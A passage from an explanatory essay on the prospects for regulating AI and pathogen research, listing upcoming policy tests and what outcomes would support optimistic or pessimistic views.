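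A federal law that requires incident reports and some outside testing looks fairly likely within a couple of years. A law that lets officials stop a profitable project before it has hurt anyone looks much less likely, unless a worse accident happens first.

### Evidence that would favour either side

Several tests are coming soon.

| What to watch | Better for the optimist | Better for the pessimist |
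|---|---|---|
| Agencies' guidance on the July 2026 pathogen policy, due by 16 January 2027 at the latest | It arrives on time and the next president keeps it | It is late or full of exceptions, or the policy lapses |
| Privately funded gain-of-function research | Congress brings it under the rules | It is still exempt in 2028 |
| The White House's deadline of 31 December for AI companies to hire safety auditors | A company that misses it pays a price | Nothing happens |
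| A federal AI law | It covers internal tests and takes effect before 2028 | It covers only products, or never passes |
| The next serious accident that investigators trace to a named company | Officials stop similar tests within weeks | A year passes without a binding rule, or the main response is more money for the race |

If a deadly accident with an undisputed culprit led to no new law, that would be good evidence for the pessimist, because governments could not excuse their inaction by saying that nobody knew whom to blame, as they could after COVID-19. Good evidence for the optimist would be a regulator delaying a popular model for months over a danger that has not yet hurt anyone, and the government backing the regulator when the company complains. More summits and voluntary pledges would be poor evidence, because both sides expect plenty of them.
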